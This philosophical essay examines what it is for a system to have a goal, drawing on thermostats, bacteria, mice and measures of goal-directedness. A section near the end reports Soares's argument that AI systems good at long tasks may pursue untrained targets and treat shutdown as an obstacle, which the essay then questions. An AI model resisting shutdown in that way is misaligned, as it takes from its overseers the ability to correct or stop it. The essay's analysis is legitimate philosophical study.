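*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) uses six pictures of 900 dots each to explain what makes a pattern objective. A computer program printed the same five black bars in every picture but added different amounts of random noise. We could send someone an exact copy of a picture by listing all 900 dots, but if there is little noise, it is quicker to describe the bars and list the exceptions. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if no one has thought of that description. In the noisiest picture, listing the exceptions uses up all the space saved by describing the bars,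 so by this standard the picture no longer contains the bar pattern.

Two people can find different real patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on what comes next in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown uses a more complicated one that predicts some of those errors but takes longer to calculate. Both get rich, and Dennett sees no need to say which has found the true pattern. Similarly, two accounts of a person's wants might predict her behavior equally well, and then there would be no fact about which was correct.

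Some philosophers want a firmer standard. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes that a system has a pattern if a short program could interpret it as having that pattern. This would rule out the claim that the lectern's vibrations are a game of chess, because the program would have to contain most of the game.

A system needs more than a short description to have a goal. A planet's orbit can be described briefly, and so can the temperature of the room with the fixed heater, which stays about 15 degrees above the temperature outside. The system also has to be plastic and persistent, like the room with the thermostat. With that condition added, Dennett's view suits the generalised notion of a goal. Once we know how the room with the thermostat would respond to changes in the weather, it is hard to see what further fact could show that it was not directed at 20 degrees.

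Dennett's view works less well for goals in the strict sense. An agent that plans and an enormous table of actions could behave identically, although only the agent represents what it is trying to do. Dennett argues that in practice his predictive strategy works well only on systems that are complicated inside. This is probably true, but it makes successful prediction good evidence of representation, not representation itself. We also cannot tell from prediction that the thermostat with the bent strip has gone wrong, because the best prediction for the temperature of its room is 26 degrees.

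### Do we project goals onto nature?

Biologists describe processes that work in very different ways as goal-directed. Okasha considers the more sceptical possibility that these processes belong together only because they provoke the same reaction in us. An animal's movements look to us as they would if the animal were consciously aiming at something, and a tadpole's growth looks as if someone had designed it to produce a frog. If that is all these cases have in common, we project goal-directedness onto nature rather than discover it there.

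This differs from Dennett's position, on which attributing a goal is justified only if it helps us predict something. On the projectivist view, two processes could provoke the same reaction in us even if thinking of them as having goals didn't help us predict either one. The view also differs from Woodfield's, on which a simple system has a goal if something inside it resembles a desire. For a projectivist, the tadpole's growth only has to remind us of how people pursue goals, whether or not anything in the tadpole resembles a desire.

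There is good evidence that people see purposes too readily. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a box with an opening. Asked to write down what happened, almost all the viewers described characters that chased, fought or hid from each other. In 2013 Deborah Kelemen and colleagues asked physical scientists to judge explanations such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe." The scientists accepted more of these explanations when they had to answer quickly, so their training had apparently taught them to suppress the habit without removing it. Okasha notes that many studies find a similar bias in young children, and suggests it may influence the scientists and philosophers who write about goals.

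However, we can only say that people see *too much* purpose if we have some other way of telling when it is there. One test is whether something adjusts to changes around it. If Heider and Simmel had drawn a wall across the big triangle's path, the triangle would have gone straight through it. It did not adjust to anything, so it was not chasing the small triangle even in the generalised sense. We can also miss purpose that is there. A single *E. coli* cell under a microscope seems to wander aimlessly, and we have to measure its runs to find out that it is heading for the sugar.

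Projectivism may therefore be right about why people first grouped these processes together. But the cell's runs towards sugar would be longer than its runs away from it even if nobody had ever found this striking.

According to Okasha, the ethologist David McFarland went further and argued that even human behaviour is not really directed at goals, and that natural selection has programmed us with the delusion that it is. He seems to have thought this because he did not believe in mental representation at all. His position is hard to accept, because having a delusion means representing something incorrectly.

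### Measuring what a goal adds to a prediction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, quantify Dennett's idea. They compare how well we can predict a system by assuming it pursues a certain goal with how well we can by assuming it acts at random. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness.

In their simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid. There is cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability. The mouse observes where the cheese is and then goes one way or the other. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. We can calculate its score in four steps:

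1. Give each outcome a value, which economists call its utility. Here, getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1.
2. For each possible rate of success, find the most random behaviour that would achieve it. In this case, the mouse goes towards the cheese with some probability q, whichever side the cheese is on.
3. Choose the value of q that best predicts what the mouse actually does.
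4. Compare that prediction with a guess that gives every option the same chance.

The second step allows for mice that want the cheese but often make mistakes. We choose the most random behaviour at each level of success so that we assume nothing about the mouse except how good it is at getting cheese.

In general, the score is the highest value we can reach, by varying the prediction, of

average of [ log (predicted probability of the action taken) − log (1/*n*) ]

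where *n* is the number of options. If a system makes several decisions, we add up the scores for all of them. With two options and logarithms to base 2, the score for our mouse is the highest value of

0.9 log₂ q + 0.1 log₂ (1 − q) + 1

| Predicted chance of going to the cheese (q) | Result for a mouse that goes there 90% of the time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 70% | 0.36 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
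| 99% | 0.32 bits |

The best prediction is 90%, so the mouse scores 0.53 bits. A prediction of 99% scores lower than one of 70%, because the mouse goes the wrong way far more than 1% of the time.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that goes there half the time scores zero. MacDermott and colleagues work out the case of a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time and get 0.19, because they use natural logarithms. That is about 0.28 bits. They also write q in terms of a "rationality parameter", β, which is zero for random behaviour and rises as the mouse gets better at reaching the cheese:

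q = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

For the mouse in our table, β is about 1.1.

We can think of the score as evidence. Suppose we watch the mouse make ten choices and it goes to the cheese in nine of them. That result is about 40 times as likely if the mouse goes to the cheese 90% of the time as if it chooses at random. Small scores can add up. *E. coli* would score very little at any moment, because its chance of tumbling depends only slightly on whether it is heading for the sugar, but it has thousands of chances to tumble in an hour.

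A system can be predictable without getting a high score. A mouse that always turns right, wherever the cheese is, reaches the cheese half the time but scores zero for that goal. Any system whose actions make no difference to the outcome also scores zero.

The measure also treats seeking and avoiding alike, which is less obviously right. A mouse that goes away from the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.53 bits, and the light-following machine with its steering connected backwards could score as highly as one that works. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that the score measures how unlikely it is that the system succeeds or fails by accident. They add that we could give a negative score to any system that does worse than chance. That would be sensible here, because we want to know which outcome the mouse is directed at.

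They also tried the measure on a simulated agent crossing a small grid, with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. As they made the agent act at random more often, its score on the measure fell towards zero. When they made the task easier by enlarging the goal area, an agent that did the task perfectly scored lower, because more ways of behaving would have succeeded.

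### What the observer still has to choose

The scores are objective in the sense that two people who set up the calculation the same way will get the same answer. But the setup involves several choices that can change the result a great deal.

An observer measuring a system's goal-directedness has to choose which outcomes to consider. The mouse that always turns right scores zero for reaching the cheese but a full bit for reaching the right-hand side. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score if its own actions count as its goal. They avoid this by measuring outcomes separate from the actions. But if the mouse is pursuing something the observer did not think to measure, its score will be misleadingly low.

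The score also depends on which options we list. Suppose we count staying put as an option, although the mouse never does it, and value it at −1 because it misses the cheese. A random guess now gives each option one chance in three. The mouse that goes to the cheese 90% of the time behaves as before but scores 1.02 bits instead of 0.53, and even a mouse that goes each way half the time scores 0.08.

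The observer also has to suggest possible goals. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area in their simulation, the agent went to the nearest part of it. They then used a version of the measure that searches many possible goals for the one that best predicts the agent's behavior. The agent's score stayed high because it behaved as if its goal were only the nearest squares. An observer who had listed only the whole area as a possible goal would have judged the agent less goal-directed than an observer who had also listed the nearest squares.

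*Introducing Project Telos* also notes that the same behaviour can be rational given many different sets of rewards. MacDermott and colleagues prove that their measure cannot always separate a goal from a step towards it. If a mouse's choice affects whether it eats the cheese only by affecting whether it reaches the cheese, the mouse must score at least as highly for reaching the cheese as for eating it. To find out whether the mouse wanted to eat, we could fix a sheet of glass over the cheese and see whether the mouse kept coming back.

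Finally, the score depends on the situations in which we observe the system, just as we could tell our two heated rooms apart only when the weather changed. In a more extreme case from MacDermott and colleagues, two almost identical systems get very different scores because one initial difference leads them into different surroundings. They suggest we might fix this by deliberately changing the surroundings and seeing which goals still predict what the system does.

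Nagel's definition already required choices like these, and we can accept them without concluding that goals are a matter of opinion. An observer who says that the room is directed at 20 degrees in mild weather does not disagree with one who says that it is not directed at 20 degrees when it is minus 15 outside.

### Objections to measuring goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They criticise both tests of behaviour and tests that look for goals inside a system.

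In one example, Rajcic and Søgaard take away the cheese a mouse is looking for. A mouse that searches hard then does no better than one that wanders about, and MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives both zero. Since zero is also the highest score any mouse could get here, Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the measure counts every way of behaving as equally directed at the cheese.

A mouse that scores zero in an empty grid may still have cheese as a goal. To find out, we would have to put some cheese back and see what the mouse did. The same problem arises with the salmon whose stream has dried up. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a low score shows a lack of evidence for a goal, not necessarily the lack of a goal.

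A system may also fail because it lacks the ability to succeed. A mouse with a blocked nose might want the cheese as much as any other mouse and still go the wrong way half the time. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Tom Everitt and colleagues propose estimating a system's capabilities separately, then comparing its behaviour with the best it could do with them. This could help with the mouse, as long as we can test its sense of smell without relying on its interest in cheese.

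Their objection about detail is harder to answer. We can always add another condition to a goal, and no finite number of observations will rule out every alternative. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow, or an end to its hunger, or it might be satisfied just to own the cheese.

Experiments can settle some of these questions. We could offer the mouse a piece of yellow soap, or feed it first and see whether it still went for the cheese. But some versions of the goal would lead to exactly the same behaviour, and Rajcic and Søgaard are right that we could never use behaviour to decide between them. On the generalised notion, we can say there is nothing to decide, as we did with the baby who may have wanted only relief. Only a goal in the strict sense could be more specific, because the mouse would then represent the cheese in one particular way.

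Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice competing for one piece of cheese. If the first mouse moves away from the cheese, the second has to decide whether the first has a poor sense of smell or is bluffing. To measure either mouse's goal, we would need to model what each expects the other to do, including what it expects the other to expect. The calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out. This is a serious practical limit, but Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

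Looking inside the system might avoid these difficulties. Xu and Rivera, in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, take this approach with neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting large sets of numbers called weights. Rajcic and Søgaard describe the method as training a second program, called a probe, to recognise goal-directed networks from their internal activity.

Rajcic and Søgaard object that systems with the same goal can work in completely different ways, so a probe trained on some of them may not work on others. They also argue that part of a goal may lie outside the system. If cheese is the only yellow thing around, a mouse might learn to look for something yellow without having any state that distinguishes cheese from other yellow things.

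To support the first point, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained probes to identify from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance, and from this they conclude that networks do not encode their goals directly.

The experiment shows that these probes could not read the task from the weights. It does not show that there was no fact about which task each network had learned, since Rajcic and Søgaard needed to know this to mark the probes' answers. They could presumably also have found out by giving each network new examples to sort. It is also doubtful that sorting counts as having a goal, as Butlin argued about AlexNet.

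Rajcic and Søgaard say that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. That seems right, but it does not make the answer subjective, because the fit depends on both the model and the system, and an observer cannot make a model fit by deciding that it does. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend instead studying artificial agents in realistic simulations, where researchers could observe features such as persistence without attributing mental states. Someone who thinks persistence is part of what a goal is can accept this recommendation and still regard the goals as real.

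### Testing for a stored goal

Observing a system from outside may not reveal why it fails. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a language model that had to reach a target square in a simple grid. It made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more obstacles. Arghal and colleagues point out that an agent like this might go wrong because it has the wrong objective, has misunderstood the grid, or cannot plan the route, so they examined the model's internal states as well as its moves.

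The right kind of internal state can be hard to find even in an animal. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, who found brain cells in mice that respond to how far the animal has progressed through a task. A mouse with such cells might not need a separate state for the goal itself.

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal. Researchers would change something and see what happens, rather than rely only on watching the system or reading its internal states.

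Our thermostats give some idea of what to look for. If we change the number stored in the electronic thermostat from 20 to 18, the heater and the air conditioner both work to keep the room at 18, and they correct for the weather as well as before. If we instead reduce the heater's power, the room gets too cold on the coldest nights but stays near 20 on mild ones, so we have made the system worse at reaching its goal without giving it a new one.

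Changing part of a system can redirect the system even if that part doesn't store a goal. In the old-fashioned thermostat, bending the metal strip moved the room from 20 to 26 degrees, as turning the dial could have done, but it would be odd to say that the strip stores the goal. A better candidate should stay the same while the room warms and cools. The contact set by the dial does, whereas the strip is designed to bend as the temperature changes.

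The two-headed flatworms suggest how a test might show that a goal is stable as well as stored. After researchers altered the worms' electrical state, the worms kept rebuilding the two-headed form when they were cut again, so the change had done more than damage their ability to rebuild their usual form.

Storing a goal in this sense requires less than representing one. The contact in a thermostat without a dial stores a goal, since we could shift it with pliers and the room would settle at a new temperature. *E. coli* has no part that specifies where the sugar is, but if we changed its receptors to respond to a different substance, it would presumably swim towards that substance instead. In both cases, something in the system helps determine which outcome it tends towards. The triangle in Heider and Simmel's film has no such part. To make it chase the disc instead of the other triangle,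 we would have to redraw its path frame by frame.

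## Is the notion too thin to be useful?

A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom without anyone specifying its path. Bedau points out that if this is enough for having a goal, then almost anything that settles into a stable state has one. Nagel admitted that a notion this broad would be superfluous.

Critics make three complaints about the generalised notion of a goal, and each needs a different answer. Some say it applies to everything. Others say it is empty, because we can invent a goal for any behaviour, or that it unifies nothing, because processes with goals work in such different ways.

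### The marble and the thermostat

Nagel tried to exclude the marble by requiring a system's variables to be independent, except where its own organisation connects them. He took the idea from Sommerhoff, and they called it "orthogonality", which means being at right angles. Directions at right angles are similarly independent, since walking north does not take anyone further east.

Suppose the bowl is part of a sphere, and a marble of mass m has rolled up the side to an angle θ from the bottom. If g is the strength of gravity, then the force pulling the marble back along the surface is

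force = m × g × sin θ

The angle of the bowl's slope determines how hard gravity pulls the marble back. At 30 degrees, the force is always half the marble's weight, and no part of the bowl could change that. In the heated room, by contrast, the temperature determines what the heater does only because a wire connects them.

| | Marble in a bowl | Room with a thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| What a disturbance changes | The marble's position | The temperature |
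| What corrects it | The pull towards the bottom | The heater |
| Could the correction differ in the same position or at the same temperature? | Only if we change the bowl or add another force | Yes, if we cut the wire |
| What remains if we break the connection | A marble with nothing to pull it back | A working heater that no longer follows the temperature |

We can take the requirement to be that the system must contain a part that corrects deviations, could act differently in the same circumstances, and acts as it does because of how it is connected to the rest of the system. The heater is such a part, and the marble and bowl have nothing like it. Bedau's sliced bowl may still seem to be a problem, because a fan could push the marble in any direction once the sides were gone, but unlike the heater, the fan would be a new part.

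This reading also helps with Bedau's more elaborate pendulums. One has a length that depends on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge and a bob that swings above an electromagnet. Neither the length nor the magnet responds to the bob's position. If we added a sensor that strengthened the magnet whenever the bob strayed from the centre, the pendulum would meet the requirement, and it would no longer seem absurd to call it directed at the centre. Some desk toys keep a small globe floating in the air in much the same way.

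A glass of iced water is a harder case than the marble. A steady wind would hold the marble a little way up the side of its bowl, but iced water stays close to 0°C in a cool room or a hot one until the ice runs out, because the melting ice absorbs the heat that comes in. The requirement still excludes iced water, since there is no connection we could cut that would leave the ice in place but stop it from melting when heat reaches it.

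Living bodies meet the requirement. When the blood becomes too concentrated, a hormone makes the kidneys retain water. Diabetes insipidus does to the kidneys roughly what cutting the wire does to the heater. People with the disease lack the hormone or do not respond to it, so their kidneys keep producing large amounts of dilute urine even when they are dehydrated.

According to *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* (Suppes, 2012), Nagel required only that no *known* law of nature connect the variables, and he accepted that his verdicts would therefore depend on the state of science. He had already remarked that people before Newton thought of falling bodies and rising smoke as seeking their natural places. It would be strange if a falling stone had a goal only until physicists learned more about gravity. We can avoid this by asking what would happen if someone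 broke a connection, since the answer doesn't depend on whether anyone knows the relevant laws.

With these changes, orthogonality works well enough to answer the complaint that everything has a goal. It still depends on how we divide a system into parts, which is sometimes a matter of judgement. Barandiaran and Rama's requirements would exclude the marble too, but also the thermostat.

### A goal for every behaviour

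Suppes also reports Nagel's observation that physicists can state the laws of classical mechanics in teleological language. A familiar example from optics is that light passing from air into water takes the quickest route between two points, as if it had compared the alternatives. If we can restate laws of nature in this way, perhaps we can find a goal for anything.

AI safety researchers often describe an intelligent system as maximising a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is. Rohin Shah, who works in the field, pointed out that we can construct such a function for any behaviour. We list every possible history, meaning every sequence of things that the system could do and that could happen to it, and give 1 to the histories that its behaviour produces and 0 to the rest.

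Suppose a robot does nothing but twitch. Each second it could either twitch or stay still, so there are eight possible histories for the first three seconds. We can define a utility function that gives 1 to "twitch, twitch, twitch" and 0 to the other seven, and the robot maximises it perfectly. If the robot had twitched, stopped and twitched again, we could have given the 1 to that history instead, so saying that it maximises some utility function doesn't rule out any behaviour.

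The function also can't predict anything new. Suppose we hold the robot's arm still during second 2. Every history that is still possible now scores 0, whether or not the robot twitches in second 3, so the function gives us no reason to expect either. We could change it to give 1 to any history in which the robot twitches whenever its arm is free, but we would have to see what the robot did after we let go to know that this was the right change.

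A common reply, close to Dennett's view, is that a goal must be simple to state and help us predict behaviour we have not yet seen. Suppose a different robot moves around a grid of 25 squares and always ends up on the same one. If it can move in four directions, recording its move from each of the other 24 squares takes 2 bits per square, or 48 bits. Naming the square it ends up on takes less than 5 bits. The shorter description is also more useful for prediction, because we would expect the robot to go round a wall if we put one up, while the list of moves would have it walk into the wall.

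Laurent Orseau and colleagues automated a comparison of this kind. Their program weighed two explanations of how something moved around a simulated space, one based on a goal and one on a mechanism, and favoured simpler explanations of both kinds. It rated something going straight to a particular area as likely to have a goal, and something running in circles as unlikely to have one.

Simplicity is not enough, however, because "keep twitching" is about as simple as a goal could be. Shah did not want to count twitching as a goal, but he said he did not know how to state the difference in theory. The generalised notion helps because twitching is what the robot does, not an outcome it can reach in different ways. If the robot pulled its arm free whenever we held it, we would have some reason to reconsider.

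In *Life 3.0*, Max Tegmark proposes a stricter test, which counts behaviour as goal-oriented only if we can explain it more easily by its effects than by its cause. This would probably exclude our thermostat, because the bending strip is as easy to understand as the goal of 20 degrees. The test seems too strict, since both explanations can be correct and useful. To avoid Shah's problem, we only have to settle on the goal before we test it. If we decide on mild nights that the room is directed at 20 degrees, we can predict its temperature when it is minus 5 outside. The prediction could fail, as it would for the room with the fixed heater.

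We assume that the room will be near 20 degrees at dawn and infer that the heater will run for most of a cold night. McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, defend this unusual kind of reasoning, in which we predict events from assumptions about later ones. They add that such explanations also need something that resembles a fallible belief. For example, if a lamp next to the thermostat warms the strip, the heater stays off and the room gets cold. To predict this, we need to know the strip's temperature as well as the temperature the thermostat normally keeps the room at. The strip's temperature may not be a belief, but it plays a similar part in the prediction.

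### What a tadpole shares with a salmon

Okasha complained that we learn nothing about how a salmon finds its stream from knowing how a tadpole becomes a frog. He also notes that biologists in general use the term "function" all the time but rarely use "goal-directed", although neuroscientists and psychologists do. This is some evidence that biologists can manage without a general notion of a goal.

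Engineers, however, have found a thin notion of a goal very useful. Suppes cites control theory as an example of how richly the physical sciences now use teleological concepts. Control theory studies how to make a system reach or maintain an outcome. Many of its results depend on how the parts of a system affect each other, not on what the parts are made of.

We can see one such result by changing the heater in our room. Suppose that, instead of switching on and off, it warms the room by half a degree an hour for every degree the room is below 20. The room never reaches 20. When it is 5 degrees outside, the room settles at 17.5, where the heater adds 1.25 degrees an hour and the room loses the same amount. When it is minus 5 outside, the room settles at about 15.8.

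Suppose the heater's output keeps rising while the room is below 20 degrees and keeps falling while it is above. The output can settle only when the room is at exactly 20, whatever the weather, provided the heater is powerful enough. Engineers call this integral feedback, because the output depends on a running total of past errors.

*E. coli* also uses feedback, to return its rate of tumbling to normal when the sugar around it stops changing. In 2000 Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues showed that this is integral feedback, which explains why the return is almost exact whether the new sugar level is high or low. They also argued that the return could not be so reliable, despite variation in the cell's chemistry, without some form of integral feedback. The cell stores its running total of past errors in small chemical groups that enzymes add to and remove from its receptors. The same mathematics explains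 why a bacterium and a heating system, which have almost no materials in common, both need something that adds up past errors.

Another result is that a loop that responds late and too strongly will swing back and forth, like the machine that overshoots a light. In the 1950s the neurologist Lawrence Stark produced such swings in the human eye. The pupil narrows in bright light, after a short delay. Stark shone a thin beam at the edge of the pupil, so that a slight narrowing blocked all the light and a slight widening let it back in. This made the loop far stronger than usual, and the pupil began to open and close about once a second.

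So understanding one goal-directed process can sometimes help us understand another. But control theory doesn't cover exactly the same systems as the generalised notion. It applies most directly where a system corrects a measurable error, and it is unclear how much of a tadpole's growth works this way. Some of the mathematics of control theory also applies to things without goals. Nagel noticed that the search in mechanics for results about stability resembles what biologists say about persistence, and the same equations can describe both a marble and a governor.

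Goal-directed processes may therefore not form a natural kind, but many useful categories do not either. Lions, spiders and sundews, for example, are all predators, although they catch their prey in very different ways, and an ecologist can often predict what will happen to the prey if the predators disappear.

### How far a goal reaches

A notion that covers both a thermostat and a woman travelling to Lisbon would be more informative if it also captured how they differ. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, suggest that researchers measure goal-directedness before trying to define it exactly. They conclude that it is a matter of degree and has at least two partly independent components. There may then be no single ranking of systems, because one system could score higher than another on one component and lower on a second.

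The biologist Michael Levin compares systems by their "cognitive light cones", meaning how far the largest goal each system can pursue extends in space and time. A bacterium's goals concern its immediate surroundings over a short time. A dog has a larger cone, but it cannot work towards something that will happen in another town next month. A person can work towards something that will happen on another continent after her death.

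Levin uses this idea to explain cancer. Cells in a healthy body exchange electrical signals and together build and maintain organs much larger than any one cell. Levin suggests that when a cell loses these connections, its light cone shrinks, and it goes back to surviving and multiplying on its own. In 2013 he and Brook Chernet reported that changing the electrical state of cells in tadpoles reduced the number of tumours produced by cancer-causing genes. The result shows that electrical signals affect whether these tumours form, but a biologist could accept that without describing the cells as having smaller goals.

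The scope of a goal is also a poor guide to how sophisticated a system is. We could connect our thermostat to a timer set to switch it on in fifty years. Levin could reply that the timer does not count because it does not correct for disturbances in the meantime. But a sea turtle does correct its course over thousands of kilometres, possibly without representing anything as distant as its beach.

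Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, look instead at how far ahead a system's model of the world extends, which they call its temporal depth. Their proposal uses the free energy principle, a theory on which systems that organise themselves behave as if they were reducing a quantity called free energy:

F = −log P(o | m) + KL[ Q(s) ‖ P(s | o, m) ]

Here o is what the system observes, s is the hidden state of the world it has to estimate, and m is its model of how states produce observations. The first term measures how surprising the observation is. The second measures how far the system's estimate Q is from the best one, and is zero if they are the same.

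Suppose a woman thinks her tea is equally likely to be hot or cool, then sees steam, which she expects from 80% of hot cups and 20% of cool ones. The chance of seeing steam was one half, so the first term is 1 bit. The best estimate is now 80% that the tea is hot. If she stays at 50%, the second term is about 0.32 bits and the free energy is 1.32 bits. If she changes her estimate to 80%, the free energy falls to 1 bit.

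She can also consider what different actions would do. A careful sip would tell her more about the temperature but might burn her tongue, whereas adding cold milk would make the tea safer to drink. According to Beni and Friston, only a system with temporal depth can compare actions in this way. It chooses between them by their *expected* free energy, which is how bad it expects the outcome to be minus how much information it expects to gain.

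They place a cup of cooling tea at the other end of the scale. How fast the tea cools depends only on the present difference between its temperature and the room's. They still credit the cup with a basic form of goal-directedness, since its temperature keeps moving toward the room's. This seems too generous, because the cup, like the marble, has no part that could correct its temperature differently in the same circumstances. The free energy principle does not help us decide such cases because, according to Beni and Friston, it can describe the cup and evolution as well as people.

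Temporal depth is more useful once we know that a system has a goal. The old-fashioned thermostat responds only to the current temperature. The electronic one looks ahead when it starts warming the room early. *E. coli* prepares for a shortage of oxygen when it detects warmth, but nothing suggests that it compares the outcomes of different actions, which the woman does whenever she plans.

Temporal depth and Levin's light cone can rank two systems in opposite orders. A chess program searches many moves ahead, but its goal does not extend beyond the board. The turtle's goal extends across an ocean, even if it responds only to the magnetic field around it now.

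### What the notion predicts

Unlike Nozick's Martians, researchers rarely have a complete account of a system's causes. They usually know what normally happens, and perhaps some of the causes, but they may not be able to predict from this what will happen after an unusual disturbance.

In 2012 Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Levin published a study of tadpoles whose eyes, jaws and other facial organs were in the wrong places. As a normal tadpole becomes a frog, these organs move to new positions. If each organ made its usual movement, an abnormal tadpole would become an equally abnormal frog. But if development is directed at a normal face, the organs should move by different amounts to make up for where they started. Many of the tadpoles became frogs with largely normal faces, after their organs had moved in ways that normal development never requires.

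This shows what researchers have to explain, though it does not explain how the organs stop in the right places. The organs cannot each be moving a fixed distance, so something in the tadpole must make an organ's movement depend on where it started.

Hill and colleagues plan to test whether their account of goal-directedness is scientifically useful by applying it to nest building in birds. Here, too, attributing a goal lets us predict something we couldn't predict from the usual sequence of events alone. If a bird stops building when its nest is deep enough, it should make extra trips after an experimenter removes some of the material. If it makes a fixed number of trips, it will stop as usual and have a shallower nest.

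The notion can also be useful for predicting what AI systems will do. In 2023 Nate Soares, who works on the risks of AI, proposed that a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Wanting in this sense is very close to what we have called towardness. Soares made no claim about whether anything in the system resembles the feeling of desire. In an example he credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, we would not normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

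Soares argued that an AI system's ability to complete long and difficult tasks will tend to come with this kind of wanting. Long plans keep running into obstacles, and a system that switched targets after every setback would rarely finish anything. He added that the target need not be the one developers trained the system to pursue. Similarly, natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, but humans invented contraception.

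If Soares is right, we can predict that a system good at long tasks will look for another method when a tool it relies on stops working. We could know every number in its neural network and still be unable, in practice, to predict this from those numbers.

Soares also expected such a system to treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle, but this does not follow from his definition. Our thermostat compensates for open windows but does nothing about someone unplugging it, and a chess program can overcome almost any defence but does not respond if its opponent overturns the board. Some of his critics also pointed out that a system might produce good plans for whatever outcome its user names, in which case the user could redirect it by naming a different one. To predict that a system will resist a shutdown, we need evidence that shutdowns are among the disturbances it compensates for.

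## Does having a goal in this sense give a system interests that count?

If a system tends towards an outcome, we can help it or get in its way. Stopping the woman from reaching Lisbon would usually wrong her. Unplugging a thermostat seems to wrong nobody, except perhaps the people who wanted a warm room. A tree is a harder case. It heals its bark and grows towards the light, very probably without feeling anything, yet we commonly say that water is good for it and acid is bad for it.

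Biocentrists take such remarks literally and hold that every living thing matters morally in its own right, while sentientists hold that only beings that can feel have interests for us to consider.

### The biocentrist argument

Moosavi, in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, examines the reasoning that biocentrists most often use to show that a tree has a good of its own. If we add the moral conclusion they want to draw, it goes like this:

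1. All living things are goal-directed systems, organised so as to maintain and reproduce themselves.
2. Whatever helps a goal-directed system reach its goals is good for it, and whatever hinders it is bad for it.
3. So all living things have a good of their own.
4. Whatever has a good of its own deserves moral consideration.
5. So all living things deserve moral consideration.

Paul Taylor gave a well-known version in *Respect for Nature* (1986). As Moosavi quotes him, an organism is a "teleological (goal-directed) centre of life" that pursues its own good in its own way. Kenneth Goodpaster had earlier pointed to the tendency of plants to maintain and heal themselves.

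In this debate, a thing can have an interest in something without caring about it. Giving up may be in a smoker's interest even if she does not care about it, and biocentrists say that water is in a tree's interest in much the same way. The comparison is imperfect, because the smoker will probably mind being ill.

Step 4 is not obvious either. Moosavi regards having a good of one's own as at most one requirement for moral consideration. Nye and Yoldas (2021) argue in *Artificial Moral Patients* that if something can be harmed in the same morally important sense as we can, it would be arbitrary to ignore that harm because the thing lacks certain intellectual abilities or biological features. But they deny that bacteria and cars can be harmed in that sense, although we speak of things being bad for them.

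The argument seems weakest in its use of the word "good". Water is good for a tree in that it keeps the tree going, much as oil is good for an engine, and that is enough to make step 2 true. Step 4 needs a sense of "good" that gives us a reason to act for the tree's sake. The argument works only if "good" means the same thing in both steps.

### What would be good for a thermostat

Only the first step depends on life. Our thermostat has a goal in the generalised sense, so by step 2 a bent strip is bad for it, and by step 4 we should take its good into account before we throw the thermostat away. Critics such as Joel Feinberg have thought this conclusion absurd enough to refute the argument. The conclusion is stranger still on Nagel's definition, under which the goal belongs to the room, heater and thermostat together. Cutting the wire would then destroy something with interests, even though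 each part still worked.

We denied that a marble in a bowl has a goal, but we can't say the same of the thermostat, because it passed the test that the marble failed.

Biocentrists usually answer that a machine's goals are not its own. Taylor called them "derivative" and those of living things "original". Basl (2014), in *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, considers two things this could mean. One is that the machine exists only because people have a use for it. But corn is also grown for our use, and a drought would still be bad for corn in an abandoned field. The other is that we can explain the machine's goals only by referring to someone else's intentions. But parents may strongly influence their child's choice of career, and a promotion still benefits the child.

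The corn is a better comparison for a thermostat than the child is, because the child cares about her career. A biocentrist has to accept that drought harms corn, though a sentientist would deny it.

Gary Varner proposed that only natural selection can give a thing interests of its own. Moosavi objects that Varner does not explain why this origin should matter. The proposal would also imply that a bacterium designed by synthetic biologists has no interests, even if it lives just like other bacteria. Bedau has argued that populations of clay crystals can meet the conditions for natural selection, though people do not generally think clay has interests that count.

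Self-maintenance seems more relevant, since a tree rebuilds itself, unlike a thermostat, but it does not show that continuing is good for the thing that maintains itself. Moosavi cites Justin Garson's example of panic disorder. After an attack, a person worries about having another and watches her body for signs of one, which makes another more likely. She also avoids the place where it happened, so she has fewer chances to learn that her fears were mistaken. The disorder helps to maintain itself in several ways, and if that were enough for having interests, a cure would harm the disorder.

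### Starting from who benefits

Moosavi concludes that no purely causal fact about a system, whether about its past or its present organisation, can show that anything is good for it. Following Bedau and others, she therefore holds that we already assume somebody benefits when we say a part has a function, rather than inferring the benefit from the function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but we call only the pumping its function, because only the pumping helps the animal.

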